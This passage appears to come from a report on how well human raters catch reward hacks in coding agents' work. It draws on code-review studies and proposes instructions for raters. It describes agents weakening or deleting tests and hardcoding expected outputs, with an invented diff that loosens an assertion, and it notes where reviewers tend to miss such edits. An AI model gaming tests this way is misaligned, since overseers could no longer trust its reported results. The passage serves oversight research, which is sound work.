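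### How large agents' changes are

Most agent-written changes in ordinary company work appear to fall well below SmartBear's limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of changes each engineer completed. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-authored. The median change grew from 35 lines in early 2025 to 61. After the company set its target, the median was 66 lines for AI-authored changes and 41 for the rest.

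A rater can read 66 lines in ten minutes at 400 lines an hour. But we can't tell from the median how large the biggest changes were, and raters will get much larger changes if the programme sets agents long tasks, like the 2,900-line "compiler".

The strain at this company came from the number of changes, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all changes. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, so these figures don't measure catch rates, but they are what we would expect from reviewers with less time for each change.

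He and colleagues did not measure how long reviewers spent reading. AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. That time includes waiting, so it can't be turned into a reading speed. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs but less so about test edits. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and was unusually keen on them, so other companies may see smaller shifts.

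### A 1,200-line change in 20 minutes

Suppose a rater has 20 minutes to review a change of 1,200 lines. The rater would have to read 3,600 lines an hour, or one line every second. That is nine times as fast as 400 lines an hour. At the slower pace, the same change would take three hours.

The experiments with usable figures all involved far slower reading:

| Reviewers | Lines per hour | Share of defects found |
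|---|---|---|
| Basili and Selby's professionals | about 50 to 130 | 55% |
| Paulk, slower reviews of own code | up to 200 | 52 to 55% |
| Paulk, faster reviews of own code | over 200 | 42 to 44% |
| Fregnan and colleagues | about 300 to 450 | 48% |
| di Biase and colleagues | about 430 to 470 | 44% |

The speeds for Fregnan and colleagues come from the time that the first and last files were on screen, and those for di Biase and colleagues come from the median review times. The people, code and defects differed too much for these rows to form a curve, but they suggest that a reviewer can read a small change at about 400 lines an hour and still catch about half of the defects.

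At 3,600 lines an hour the catch rate should be lower, but the available data give wildly different answers about how much. In Paulk's regressions, each extra hour spent per thousand lines raised the catch rate by 2 to 4 percentage points. Reading at 400 lines an hour takes 2.5 hours per thousand lines, and reading at 3,600 takes 0.28 hours. The predicted loss is therefore

(2.5 − 0.28) × 2 to 4 points = 4 to 9 points

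which would leave a 50% catch rate at 41 to 46%. This can't be right. The same formula takes away only about one more point if the rater spends no time on the change at all, so it clearly doesn't hold at such speeds.

The Cisco data suggest the other extreme. If reviewers find a fixed number of defects an hour, then reviewing similar code nine times as fast divides the catch rate by nine, from 50% to about 6%. But the constant hourly rate may only reflect the time reviewers spend writing up what they find.

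None of these studies randomly assigned reviewers to read code with a known number of defects at different speeds, including speeds near 3,600 lines an hour, so there is not yet a reliable multiplier for speed. There isn't one for size either.

A rater in this position will probably not read every line at the same speed anyway. In 20 minutes, a person can read about 133 lines at 400 lines an hour and skim or skip the rest. If skimming finds nothing and careful reading catches half of the hacks, then

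catch rate = chance that the rater reads the relevant lines carefully × 50%

If the 133 lines are a random ninth of the change, this again gives about 6%. If the rater goes straight to the right file four times out of five, it gives 40%. The chance of reading a test edit in the last file of a long list could be well below one in nine. A rater could notice a huge table of stored answers while skimming, though.

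A programme can reasonably keep the starting range for changes of up to about 400 lines that raters read at no more than 500 lines an hour. For larger changes or faster reading, it should expect a lower catch rate and measure it by planting the same hacks in short and long changes and recording how long raters spend on each. If it can pay for only 20 minutes on a 1,200-line change that needs three hours, it will get more from choosing 133 lines for the rater to read at the same speed than from asking for a quick look at all of them.

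## Adjusting for who the reviewer is

Two raters given the same change and the same 20 minutes can catch very different numbers of hacks. The starting range of 30 to 60% describes group averages, and any one rater may fall well outside it. People who check manufactured goods also vary widely. *A method of evaluating inspector's performance differences and job requirements* describes large individual differences as among the most consistent findings about industrial inspection.

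### How far apart reviewers are

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, review one small and two large changes to the text editor jEdit, which none of them had ever contributed to. The large changes contained 9 and 10 defects, nearly all planted. Participants found 35% of these defects on average, with a standard deviation of 2.09 defects for one change and 2.23 for the other. A person one standard deviation below the average therefore found about 12%, and a person one above it about 58%.

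Some of that spread is luck, because the same person would find a few more or fewer defects on another day. Let n be the number of defects, p the average share found, and s the standard deviation of the number found. If each person has a personal catch rate and finds defects independently at that rate, then

variance of personal catch rates = (s² − n × p × (1 − p)) / (n × (n − 1))

For the change with nine defects, this is (4.37 − 2.05) / 72 = 0.032, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. For the other change, the standard deviation is 17 points. If raters vary as much around an average of 50%, about two-thirds of them will have catch rates between 32% and 68%. Participants chose how long to spend, so the differences between people in these estimates include differences in effort.

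A large programme can mostly ignore this spread when estimating its overall catch rate. The average of ten raters picked at random has a standard deviation of about 6 points (18 / √10). With only two raters it is 13 points, so the estimate depends heavily on who they are.

### People against procedure

The best industrial evidence comes from Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*. They followed 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, where a team was building a compiler for telephone-switch software. For each inspection they drew reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11, and varied the procedure: how many people reviewed the code, whether one or two groups did so, and whether the author repaired the first group's defects before the second group started. Then they modelled the number of real defects found. The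 sums of squares in their analysis divide the variation roughly as follows:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Procedure | 2% |
| Size of the code | 16% |
| Part of the compiler | 12% |
| Whether reviewer B or reviewer F took part | 18% |
| Unexplained | 52% |

Two of the 11 people accounted for about nine times as much variation as the whole procedure. The 18% is probably too high, because the statistical method selected B and F because they stood out in these same data. The model also can't separate the effects of authors from those of parts of the compiler, since most parts had a single author. It predicts the number of defects found, not the catch rate, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the reviewers differed only because some got worse code.

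The study doesn't show why B and F stood out. Porter and colleagues left experience out of their analysis because they had no measure of it, although *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that they found the reviewers' level of expertise to be the best predictor. All 11 regular reviewers had been with the organisation for at least five years, had similar backgrounds and had received inspection training. This similarity makes the result more useful to someone hiring raters, who will often have to choose between candidates with similar CVs.

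The weaker reviewers were also weak in different ways. H and I raised few issues of any kind. J and K raised many, but the team dropped most of them at its meeting. E and G also raised many, mostly about maintenance, such as missing comments or departures from coding standards. Telling raters to report more might help someone like H, but would probably make J worse.

### Does expertise explain the difference?

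In *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews*, Sauer and colleagues (2000) apply a theory of group performance from behavioural research to argue that how many defects a review finds depends mainly on each individual's expertise at the task. If so, organisations should worry less about how they run reviews and more about who can read code well. The paper sets out propositions for others to test.

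Porter and colleagues' result fits the first half of this argument, that individuals matter more than procedure. For the second half, Baum and colleagues measured reviewers' experience and ability in several ways. The table shows how strongly some of these measures correlated with the number of defects found, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. A defect is "spread-out" if a reviewer must combine information from several parts of the code to find it, or can find it much more easily that way.

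| Characteristic | All defects | Spread-out defects |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Professional experience | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Height of the person's screen | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| How often the person reviews code | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Working memory | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Experience with Java, the language used | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Experience helped a little, about as much as having a tall screen. Screen height may reflect some other difference, since the 16 participants tested at one company had standardised hardware and also did better than those online. When the researchers used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of all defects found, it kept only time. Each extra 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect out of 22, though finding defects also takes time.

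Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. The researchers measured it by having people remember letters while doing arithmetic. It made almost no difference to finding defects that were visible in one place. For finding defects spread across several places, a high score seemed to be necessary but not sufficient. Many test edits are spread out in this way, including the one in the discount example. A programme could test raters' memory, but it is simpler to show the instruction, the code and the changed test side by side so that raters have less to remember.

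Baum and colleagues tried to reduce that load by changing the order in which the review tool showed the parts of a change. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the order expected to be better and 7.0 with the other. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the study had fewer than the 60 participants the researchers had calculated they needed. Rahman and Codabux report in *Breaking the Alphabet* that 66% of reviewers want to customise the order of files. This is a reason to offer the option, though it doesn't show that reviewers would catch more defects with it.

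The size of the change mattered far more than the reviewer's experience. In the 31-line change, 38 of 50 people (76%) noticed that a function call had two arguments swapped. Of the 25 people whose first large change was one of 490 lines, only 9 noticed one similar mistake in it and 8 noticed another. The small change always came first and the mistakes weren't identical, but the gap of about 40 percentage points is bigger than any effect of experience in this experiment.

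The evidence that experience helps is even weaker for security reviews. In one experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may be a greater willingness to flag things.

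In *Do Individuals' Experience and Task Training Really Affect Software Review Performance?*, Wong and Wilson (2003) tested the theory directly by giving 192 students an hour to find defects in a design document. Reviewing experience correlated at 0.18 with the number of real defects found, which explains about 3% of the variation. Software industry experience correlated at 0.05. The paper counts the 0.05 as weak support, but among 192 people a correlation that small is indistinguishable from zero. Previous training in reviewing had no significant effect. The students averaged only three months of reviewing experience and 11 months in industry, so the study is little evidence of what ten years might do.

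Sauer and colleagues could fairly reply that none of this measures what they meant. Their paper stresses expertise in reading code, and a person can write software for ten years without becoming good at reading it. Years of experience with a language such as Java are therefore a poor measure of that expertise. But if skilled readers can be recognised only by how many defects they find, no evidence could show the theory to be wrong. This isn't a problem for hiring, because a programme can measure the skill without explaining it.

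### Years of work, knowledge of the codebase and knowledge of the defect

"Experience" covers at least three things, and the evidence differs for each.

Years of work experience are the easiest thing to check about a reviewer but, as the results above show, a weak guide. They may also affect what kind of help a reviewer needs. *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections* (Carver, 2003) reports signs in earlier data that very detailed procedures made experienced inspectors find fewer defects, while less experienced ones needed the detail. Skill in the programming language may matter more than years of experience. In an experiment with AI-written code, people who were more proficient in Python detected more of the silent defects, although Java experience made no difference in Baum and colleagues' experiment.

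There is better evidence from ordinary projects that knowledge of the codebase matters. *Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors*, a briefing on 18 studies, reports that expertise in the relevant subsystem is a good indicator of review quality. The evidence comes from more than 100,000 reviews in open-source projects and further work at Microsoft, Mozilla and elsewhere. A study described in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) found that parts of a program were more likely to be defect-prone if their reviewers had neither written nor reviewed much of that code. But the same paper describes a result in which general coding experience had the largest effect on how useful a reviewer's comments were, and familiarity with the file had no effect.

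These studies observed projects as they ran, so they can't provide a catch rate, and the way projects assigned reviewers may have skewed the results. If a project sends its riskiest changes to its best reviewers, those reviewers will appear to miss more defects. That may be why one analysis of security reviews found that more experienced reviewers were more likely to miss a vulnerability.

Knowledge of the defect type means having seen this sort of problem before and knowing where to look for it. In the Chromium browser project, files were less likely to contain vulnerabilities if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews of vulnerability fixes, whereas files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable. The finding about experience is also only a correlation, but it seems especially relevant to reward hacks, which take a few recognisable forms. Someone who has seen a cache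 that no computation ever fills will recognise the next one quickly.

Contracted raters usually have years of experience, because recruiters ask for it and it is easy to see on a CV. They seldom know the codebase, since each task may come from a different project. Whether they can recognise reward hacks depends almost entirely on the rating programme, because ordinary code review gives little practice at spotting deliberately rigged tests.

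Raters' unfamiliarity with the code is no reason to lower the starting range. Basili and Selby's readers and Baum and colleagues' participants didn't know the code they reviewed either, so the experiments already include that handicap. Raters' seniority is not a good reason to raise the range. Unfamiliarity with reward hacks is a reason to stay in the lower half, at least until raters have seen some examples.

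### Choosing raters by trial

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, once hired a security engineer by having candidates audit an obscure web application. As Harihareswara recounts, the person then responsible for security reviews translated the application's variable names and comments, audited it himself, and found 12 vulnerabilities. The foundation hired the candidate who found 13, though he could not later confirm the exact numbers. Finding more than the answer key lists is a good sign in a candidate, and it shows why graders should check extra findings before marking them as false alarms.

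For raters, the trial should consist of real or realistic agent changes, some with known hacks and some sound. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful model for preparing them. Before planting 48 problems in 12 small programs, the team had two of the researchers and a professional developer review the originals. They also avoided problems that were too easy to find, such as bugs that crash the program. Candidates should get the same tool, instructions and time per change as they would on the job. Otherwise, the trial may select people who do well only when they have extra time.

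A trial needs more hacks than one might expect. Someone with a true catch rate of 50% has about a 5% chance of catching at least 8 out of 10, so among 20 average candidates, one will probably look excellent. The remedy is to pull each score towards the group average:

estimated catch rate = average + n / (n + 7) × (score − average)

Here n is the number of hacks in the trial. The 7 comes from the spread estimated above, as 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.032 − 1, and a programme should replace it once it knows how much its own raters vary. For a candidate who catches 80% when the average is 50%:

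| Hacks in the trial | Caught | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 68% |
| 20 | 16 | 72% |
| 40 | 32 | 76% |

A trial with twenty hacks is a reasonable compromise. If catch rates follow a bell curve, hiring the best third of candidates on such a trial should raise the average catch rate by about 17 points (1.09 × √(20/27) × 18), because the top third of a bell curve averages 1.09 standard deviations above the mean. Hiring the most experienced third would raise it by 7 or 8 points if the correlation in Baum and colleagues' experiment held, and would not raise it if the result from the 30 security reviewers held.

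How often a candidate wrongly flags sound changes matters as much as how many hacks they catch. Suppose one candidate catches 80% of hacks and flags 30% of sound changes, and another catches 70% and flags 5%. In 1,000 changes with 50 hacks, the first catches 40 and raises 285 false alarms, while the second catches 35 and raises about 48. The second is the better hire unless someone has time to check the extra flags.

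The trial takes ten hours if each of the 20 hacks and 40 sound changes takes ten minutes, which is a lot to ask of an applicant. A programme can instead hire provisionally and mix the known cases into the first few weeks of paid work. Raters are also less likely to read with unusual care there than in a trial. The programme should score test edits and hardcoded outputs separately, since a rater may be good at catching one and poor at catching the other.

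## Telling raters what to look for and getting them to read the tests

Telling raters what to look for is easier than finding better raters, which takes a trial and a pool of candidates. It takes one sentence, and in one experiment such a sentence raised the catch rate from 12% to 54%. The best evidence concerns security flaws, which resemble reward hacks in that many reviewers can spot them but don't normally look for them.

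### Warning reviewers that a flaw is present

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The researchers presented this as an ordinary code review and did not mention security. The code accepted a value from the user without checking it, and each participant got one of two versions at random. In one, the value went straight into a database query, which allows SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. In the other, the value was the number of extra holiday days an employee wanted to buy, and a negative number would make the company pay the employee. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug.

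After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found after the warning, among those who had missed it | 13 of 28 (46%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |
| Found in the end | 65 of 80 (81%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |

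The two flaws have the same cause and similar fixes, but programmers learn the pattern of SQL injection from textbooks. The warning helped most when reviewers already knew the pattern. All 13 people who found the SQL injection on the second attempt said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Of the 45 who never found the unchecked number, some said they hadn't paid enough attention or had concentrated on other things, and eight had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

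No group reread the code without a warning, so some of the improvement may come from reading it twice. But nobody who had missed the ordinary bug found it on the second reading, which suggests that rereading alone did little. The warning also told participants that a flaw was there, whereas a programme can honestly tell its raters only that there might be one.

### Naming the target in advance, with and without a checklist

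A second experiment comes closer to a rater's position. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 people review 160 lines of Java that registered new users on a website. The code wrote users' private details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. The researchers told everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. They then assigned participants at random to four sets of instructions:

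| Instructions | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw | Both flaws combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 12% |
| Look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) | 54% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) | 51% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this change | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) | 57% |

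(The paper misprints the 68% as 61%.)

The instruction raised the catch rate about four and a half times. The paper's headline claim, that it made people eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, is a ratio of odds. Neither number should be used to multiply the starting range of 30 to 60%, because participants in most of the experiments behind that range already knew they were looking for defects. The range is better treated as applying only to raters who have been told what to look for. Raters who haven't been told about reward hacks could do far worse, as the 12% catch rate without the instruction shows.

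Participants' explanations suggest that naming the target works because it tells people both where to look and that the job is theirs. One who had received no security instruction reported "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Three others thought finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed someone would do a separate security assessment. A rater could easily assume that someone else will check the tests.

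The instruction may also change what reviewers choose to report. Someone who noticed MD5 but let it pass in an ordinary review might have mentioned it when asked about security. If so, the instruction would probably also raise the false alarm rate, which Braz and colleagues don't report.

Telling people to look for security issues doesn't give them the knowledge to recognize one. Among people given this instruction, lack of knowledge or experience was the most common explanation for missing the MD5 flaw. The checklists didn't solve this either. One participant who had a checklist still judged MD5 a good choice, and others ignored the list or read it only after finishing the review. Of the 76 people who received a checklist, 32 thought it had helped, but the 76 as a group did no better than people given only the instruction. The groups were small enough that the comparison could have missed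 a real benefit of ten points.

Other studies also give little evidence that checklists help. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009) found that students caught 35% of defects with a checklist and 43% without one, but the difference was not significant. Checklists made no clear difference in the 308 industrial inspections either. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) compared a plain checklist with a guided one that set out a reviewing strategy. According to the Swiss research magazine Horizons, the plain one worked better for complex changes because reviewers could choose how to go through the code. A programme should therefore name the hacks and keep the rest of its instructions short.

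Raters who are told to look for test edits may still notice other problems. Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or reminders*, studied a similar question by showing 85 developers an earlier reviewer's comment about one bug. The comment reminded people of a type of bug they would otherwise have overlooked, and it didn't make them any less likely to find other types.

### How seldom reviewers discuss tests

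Telling raters to look for test edits will achieve little if they never reach the test files. Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018), in *When Testing Meets Code Review*, examined more than 300,000 reviews from three large open-source projects. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, repeated the analysis on six GitHub projects. Both studies counted how many files received at least one comment and left out reviews with no comments. "Production code" here means the program itself, not its tests.

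| | Spadini and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production files, in changes that also include tests | 43% | 36% |
| Test files, in those same changes | 29% | 27% |
| Production files, in changes without tests | 44% | 39% |
| Test files, in changes with nothing else | 48% | 38% |

When reviewers see only tests, they comment on them about as often as on other code. When tests arrive together with production code, as they normally do from an agent, the tests get fewer comments. This is a reason to show raters the test changes as a separate step.

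Few of the comments on tests concern what a test edit would change. Spadini and colleagues sorted 600 comments on test files by topic. Of the 35% that proposed improvements, 6% were about wrong assertions, the lines that compare the program's output with the expected result. Of the 9% that pointed out defects, 14% were about assertions. Together that makes

0.35 × 0.06 + 0.09 × 0.14 = 3%

or about 20 comments in 600. Some of those only asked for a clearer way of writing the same check.

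The files may have contained few wrong assertions, so this doesn't prove that reviewers overlook them. Comments are also a poor sign that reviewers have caught defects. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), an analysis of 330,343 proposed changes on GitHub, found that files with more comments were no less likely to be involved in later bug fixes.

Automation may further reduce attention to tests. Sun and colleagues studied six projects that adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run a project's tests automatically on every proposed change. In two of them, Pandas and Spark, comments on test files dropped sharply when the project adopted it. In three others, the typical change had almost no comments on its tests before or after. Across all six, attention did not shift significantly from tests to production code, but it did when the researchers excluded VSCode, where only 236 of 24,796 comments concerned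 a test file.

The drop in Pandas and Spark is what we would expect if reviewers took a passing result as a reason not to read the tests. Reviewers with that habit would miss edits to the tests.

### Reading the tests first

The simplest remedy is to change the order of reading. In an experiment with 93 developers, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, planted bugs and maintainability issues, such as misleading names, in two changes to a Pac-Man game. Some participants saw the tests first and others saw the production code first. Both groups could switch between the two by clicking a button. On average they found:

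| | Tests first | Production code first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% |
| Bugs in the production code | 28% | 33% |
| Maintainability issues in the production code | 8% | 21% |
| Maintainability issues in the tests | 18% | 13% |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s |

Reading the tests first more than doubled the catch rate for bugs in them, but reduced the share of maintainability issues found in the production code by more than half. The other differences, including the difference in time taken, could be due to chance. This is a good trade-off for a programme that wants to catch test edits. If the same raters also score the code's readability, they should do so in a separate step.

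Participants who started with the production code had to click to see any tests, so part of the gap may come from people who hardly opened them. That makes the result more relevant to raters, who can skip a test file just as easily. Even participants who saw the tests first missed 60% of the bugs in them.

Raters are unlikely to read the tests first unless asked to. Spadini and colleagues also surveyed 103 developers who said they reviewed tests. Only 18% always or almost always started with the tests, and 40% never or almost never did. Many considered tests less important than production code, and others followed the order in which the review tool listed the files. Some saw no point in judging a test before they knew what the code was supposed to do.

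That last objection matters for agents' work. Developers who prefer to start with the tests say they concisely describe what the code should do. If an agent has altered a test, that description is wrong. In the discount example, a rater who began with the altered test would learn that a member's order of exactly 100 gets no discount, and would then see that the code matches. Raters should therefore read the task before the tests.

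### Judging whether an assertion is right

Even a rater who reads the changed line may not see what is wrong with it. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a description and an AI-written assertion about its result, and asked whether the assertion was correct. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5.

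In rater terms, this is a catch rate of 49% with a false alarm rate of 26%. Flagging 26% of the assertions at random would catch 26% of the incorrect ones, so careful reading added only 23 percentage points.

One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion compared this result with a list that could contain duplicates, so it would reject some correct answers. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

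Kaufman and colleagues counted an assertion as incorrect if it rejected at least one valid result, whereas an agent that weakens an assertion makes it accept invalid results. The participants' ratings of completeness, meaning how fully an assertion described what the function should do, are more relevant to this kind of edit. For correct assertions, these ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 (about 3% of the variation) with a measure of how many bugs the assertion could detect, so people had only a faint sense of how much an assertion checked.

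Unlike the participants in this experiment, raters can see the old assertion directly above the new one in a diff, and comparing two lines is probably easier than judging one alone.

Explanations are unlikely to make up for a lack of care. Comments describing the assertion did not improve accuracy, even when they were exact. People who saw an incomplete comment were less accurate than people who saw an exact one, and more confident than people who saw none. Agents often explain their own changes, but a rater should still read the line rather than rely on the explanation.

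Participants spent an average of 123 seconds on an incorrect assertion when they correctly rejected it and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted it. At 123 seconds each, checking ten changed assertions would take all of a rater's 20 minutes, leaving no time to read production code. Neither programming experience nor experience of writing assertions predicted who would do well.

### How the two hacks compare with ordinary bugs

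An ordinary bug can be anywhere in a change, but a reward hack has to affect the test results, so it will usually be in the test files, in the scripts that run them, or in code that treats the tested inputs specially. Hacks are therefore easier to search for than bugs if the rater knows to look for them, but harder to notice by chance because the visible tests pass.

A deleted test is plain to anyone who opens the file, since the diff shows a block of removed lines. A weakened assertion can be a change of one character. This invented example tests the function that counts working days:

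```diff
--- tests/test_workdays.py
+++ tests/test_workdays.py
 def test_two_weeks():
-    assert working_days("2026-03-02", "2026-03-13") == 10
+    assert working_days("2026-03-02", "2026-03-13") >= 10
```

That period has ten working days. A function that wrongly counts the weekend returns 12, which fails the old test but passes the new one. The new line is still true of correct code, so a rater who only checks whether it is true won't object. The rater has to ask which wrong answers it now lets through.

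A hardcoded output sits in the production code, where raters already look, but a rater who has never seen one may mistake it for a legitimate lookup table, such as a list of the number of days in each month. The difference is that a hardcoded output's entries come from the tests and not from the subject of the task. MD5 poses a similar problem, because it is also visible in the code but may look like a sensible choice to a reader who hasn't come across it before.

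No experiment here measured catch rates for these hacks, but each has a rough counterpart:

| Hack | Closest comparison | Catch rate without direction | Catch rate with direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted test, once the file is open | SQL injection, before and after the warning | 65% | 81% |
| Weakened assertion | Bugs in tests, with production code or tests first | 17% | 40% |
| Hardcoded output | The log and MD5 flaws, without and with the instruction | 12% | 54% |

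The 81% is generous because it includes a second look by people who knew there was something to find. For the other two hacks, a programme that gives raters no direction should plan for them to catch 10 to 20%, well below the starting range. With direction, reasonable first guesses are 40% for weakened assertions and 50% for hardcoded outputs.

Directing raters to the tests can also go too far, because raters who flag every test change will raise too many false alarms. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23% of agents' commits added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) found test changes in 49.6% of agents' pull requests that changed code. If half of all sound pull requests include test changes, flagging every pull request with a test change gives a false alarm rate of 50%.

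Adding a test usually leaves the existing ones as strict as they were, so raters should concentrate on lines that the agent removed or changed in existing tests. A script can list the files that contain these changes.

### A short instruction for raters

A programme could give its raters the seven lines below. Nobody has tested them as a set, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

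1. *"The agent may have weakened the tests or stored the expected answers in the code. Look for both."* This line has the strongest support. A similar sentence about security raised the catch rate from 12% to 54% in the experiment by Braz and colleagues.

2. *"Read the task first, and write down what the code should return for one or two inputs."* Basili and Selby's readers worked in a similar way, by comparing the code with its specification. The main reason for doing this first is that an altered test would otherwise teach the rater the wrong answer. None of the experiments tested this order.

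3. *"Open every changed test file before you read the rest of the code."* Participants who saw the tests first found 40% of the bugs in them, compared with 17% for those who saw the production code first. The tool can enforce this line by showing the tests first.

4. *"For each assertion that the agent removed or altered, name a wrong answer that would now pass."* Kaufman and colleagues asked ten developers to think aloud while judging assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example that broke it, usually to confirm a suspicion. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. This is a small sample, and it doesn't show that looking for examples improves the catch rate.

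5. *"Choose an input that no test uses, and work out what the code returns for it."* This follows from how hardcoded outputs work. For the working-days function, any other period that includes a weekend would expose the fault. The line has no experiment behind it, and it can't catch stored answers that sit beside a correct general solution.

6. *"Do not treat passing tests or the agent's explanation as proof that the change is sound."* Comments didn't help people judge assertions, and incomplete ones made them more confident. The evidence that passing tests discourage review is weaker, since it rests mainly on two of the projects that Sun and colleagues studied.

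7. *"Answer separately whether the agent weakened the tests, whether it hardcoded outputs and whether the code is correct, even if you have already found a fault."* Eight participants in the holiday experiment mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. However, Braz and colleagues found no significant link overall between finding the bug and missing the vulnerability. The better reason for separate answers is that they let the programme calculate a catch rate for each hack.

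## Checking the estimate against studies of people judging AI-written code

Nearly all the evidence behind the starting range of 30 to 60% comes from code that people wrote. An AI system's code might be harder to judge, because it usually looks finished and has passed some tests. A few experiments have checked people's judgments of such code against whether it was actually correct, and found catch rates from about 33% to 70%. The starting range therefore fits ordinary mistakes fairly well. There is much less evidence about reward hacks.

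### Defects that pass the checks

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest to a rater's job. Its 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python, and 23 rated themselves as intermediate programmers. Each person asked a coding agent to write six short functions, for tasks such as merging room bookings or working out members' bills. Two of the six were correct, two visibly failed the automatic checks, and two had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks.

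Participants couldn't see what the checks tested, but the instructions told them the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. Once the checks passed, they decided for themselves when the work was finished.

The researchers obtained usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects. Participants found and repaired the defect in 28 of them, or 39%. The average hides a wide spread:

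| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping bookings of a room | also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 8.7 min |
| List who attended each class | drops people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 7.3 min |
| Show each machine's current status | keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7.9 min |
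| Build a waiting list without duplicates | keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 6.4 min |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again in the last step | 6 of 12 (50%) | 10.1 min |
| Work out what each member owes | ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6.1 min |

Each percentage is rough because only about a dozen people did each task, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a range from 8 to 75%. People spent longer on the room bookings than on the refunds, but the extra time didn't make up for the harder defect. The booking defect was a single extra character, `<=` where the code needed `<`. A weakened assertion can be just as small. The machine status and waiting list tasks contained nearly the same mistake, and people resolved it about equally often in both.

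Raters would seem excellent if a programme planted only defects like the missing refunds, and useless if it planted only defects like the merged bookings.

The 39% also understates how many defects people noticed, because it excludes four cases in which the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Adding those gives 32 of 71, or 45%, which is the better figure to compare with a catch rate because a rater has to report defects, not fix them.

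### Where people stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues traced each of the 71 attempts through a series of steps, using records of what participants typed, ran and asked the agent:

| Step | Attempts that got this far |
|---|---|
| Started a task with a silent defect | 71 |
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
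| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

The most common problem was that people's checks were not relevant. In 23 failed attempts, people only reran an example they had been given, asked the agent in general terms to check its own work, or did something similar. Another six relied on the required check alone, bringing the total to 29 of the 43 failures. More checks of the same kind would not have helped, because the code was likely to pass them.

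In the refund task, rerunning the supplied example doesn't expose the defect because the code gives the right answer. Testing a cancelled charge is relevant to the requirements, but it doesn't expose the defect either, because the code handles cancellations correctly. A person has to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member, and notice that the balance isn't zero. In the tag task, one participant saw that the supplied example never mixed capital and lowercase letters, tried that case and found the defect.

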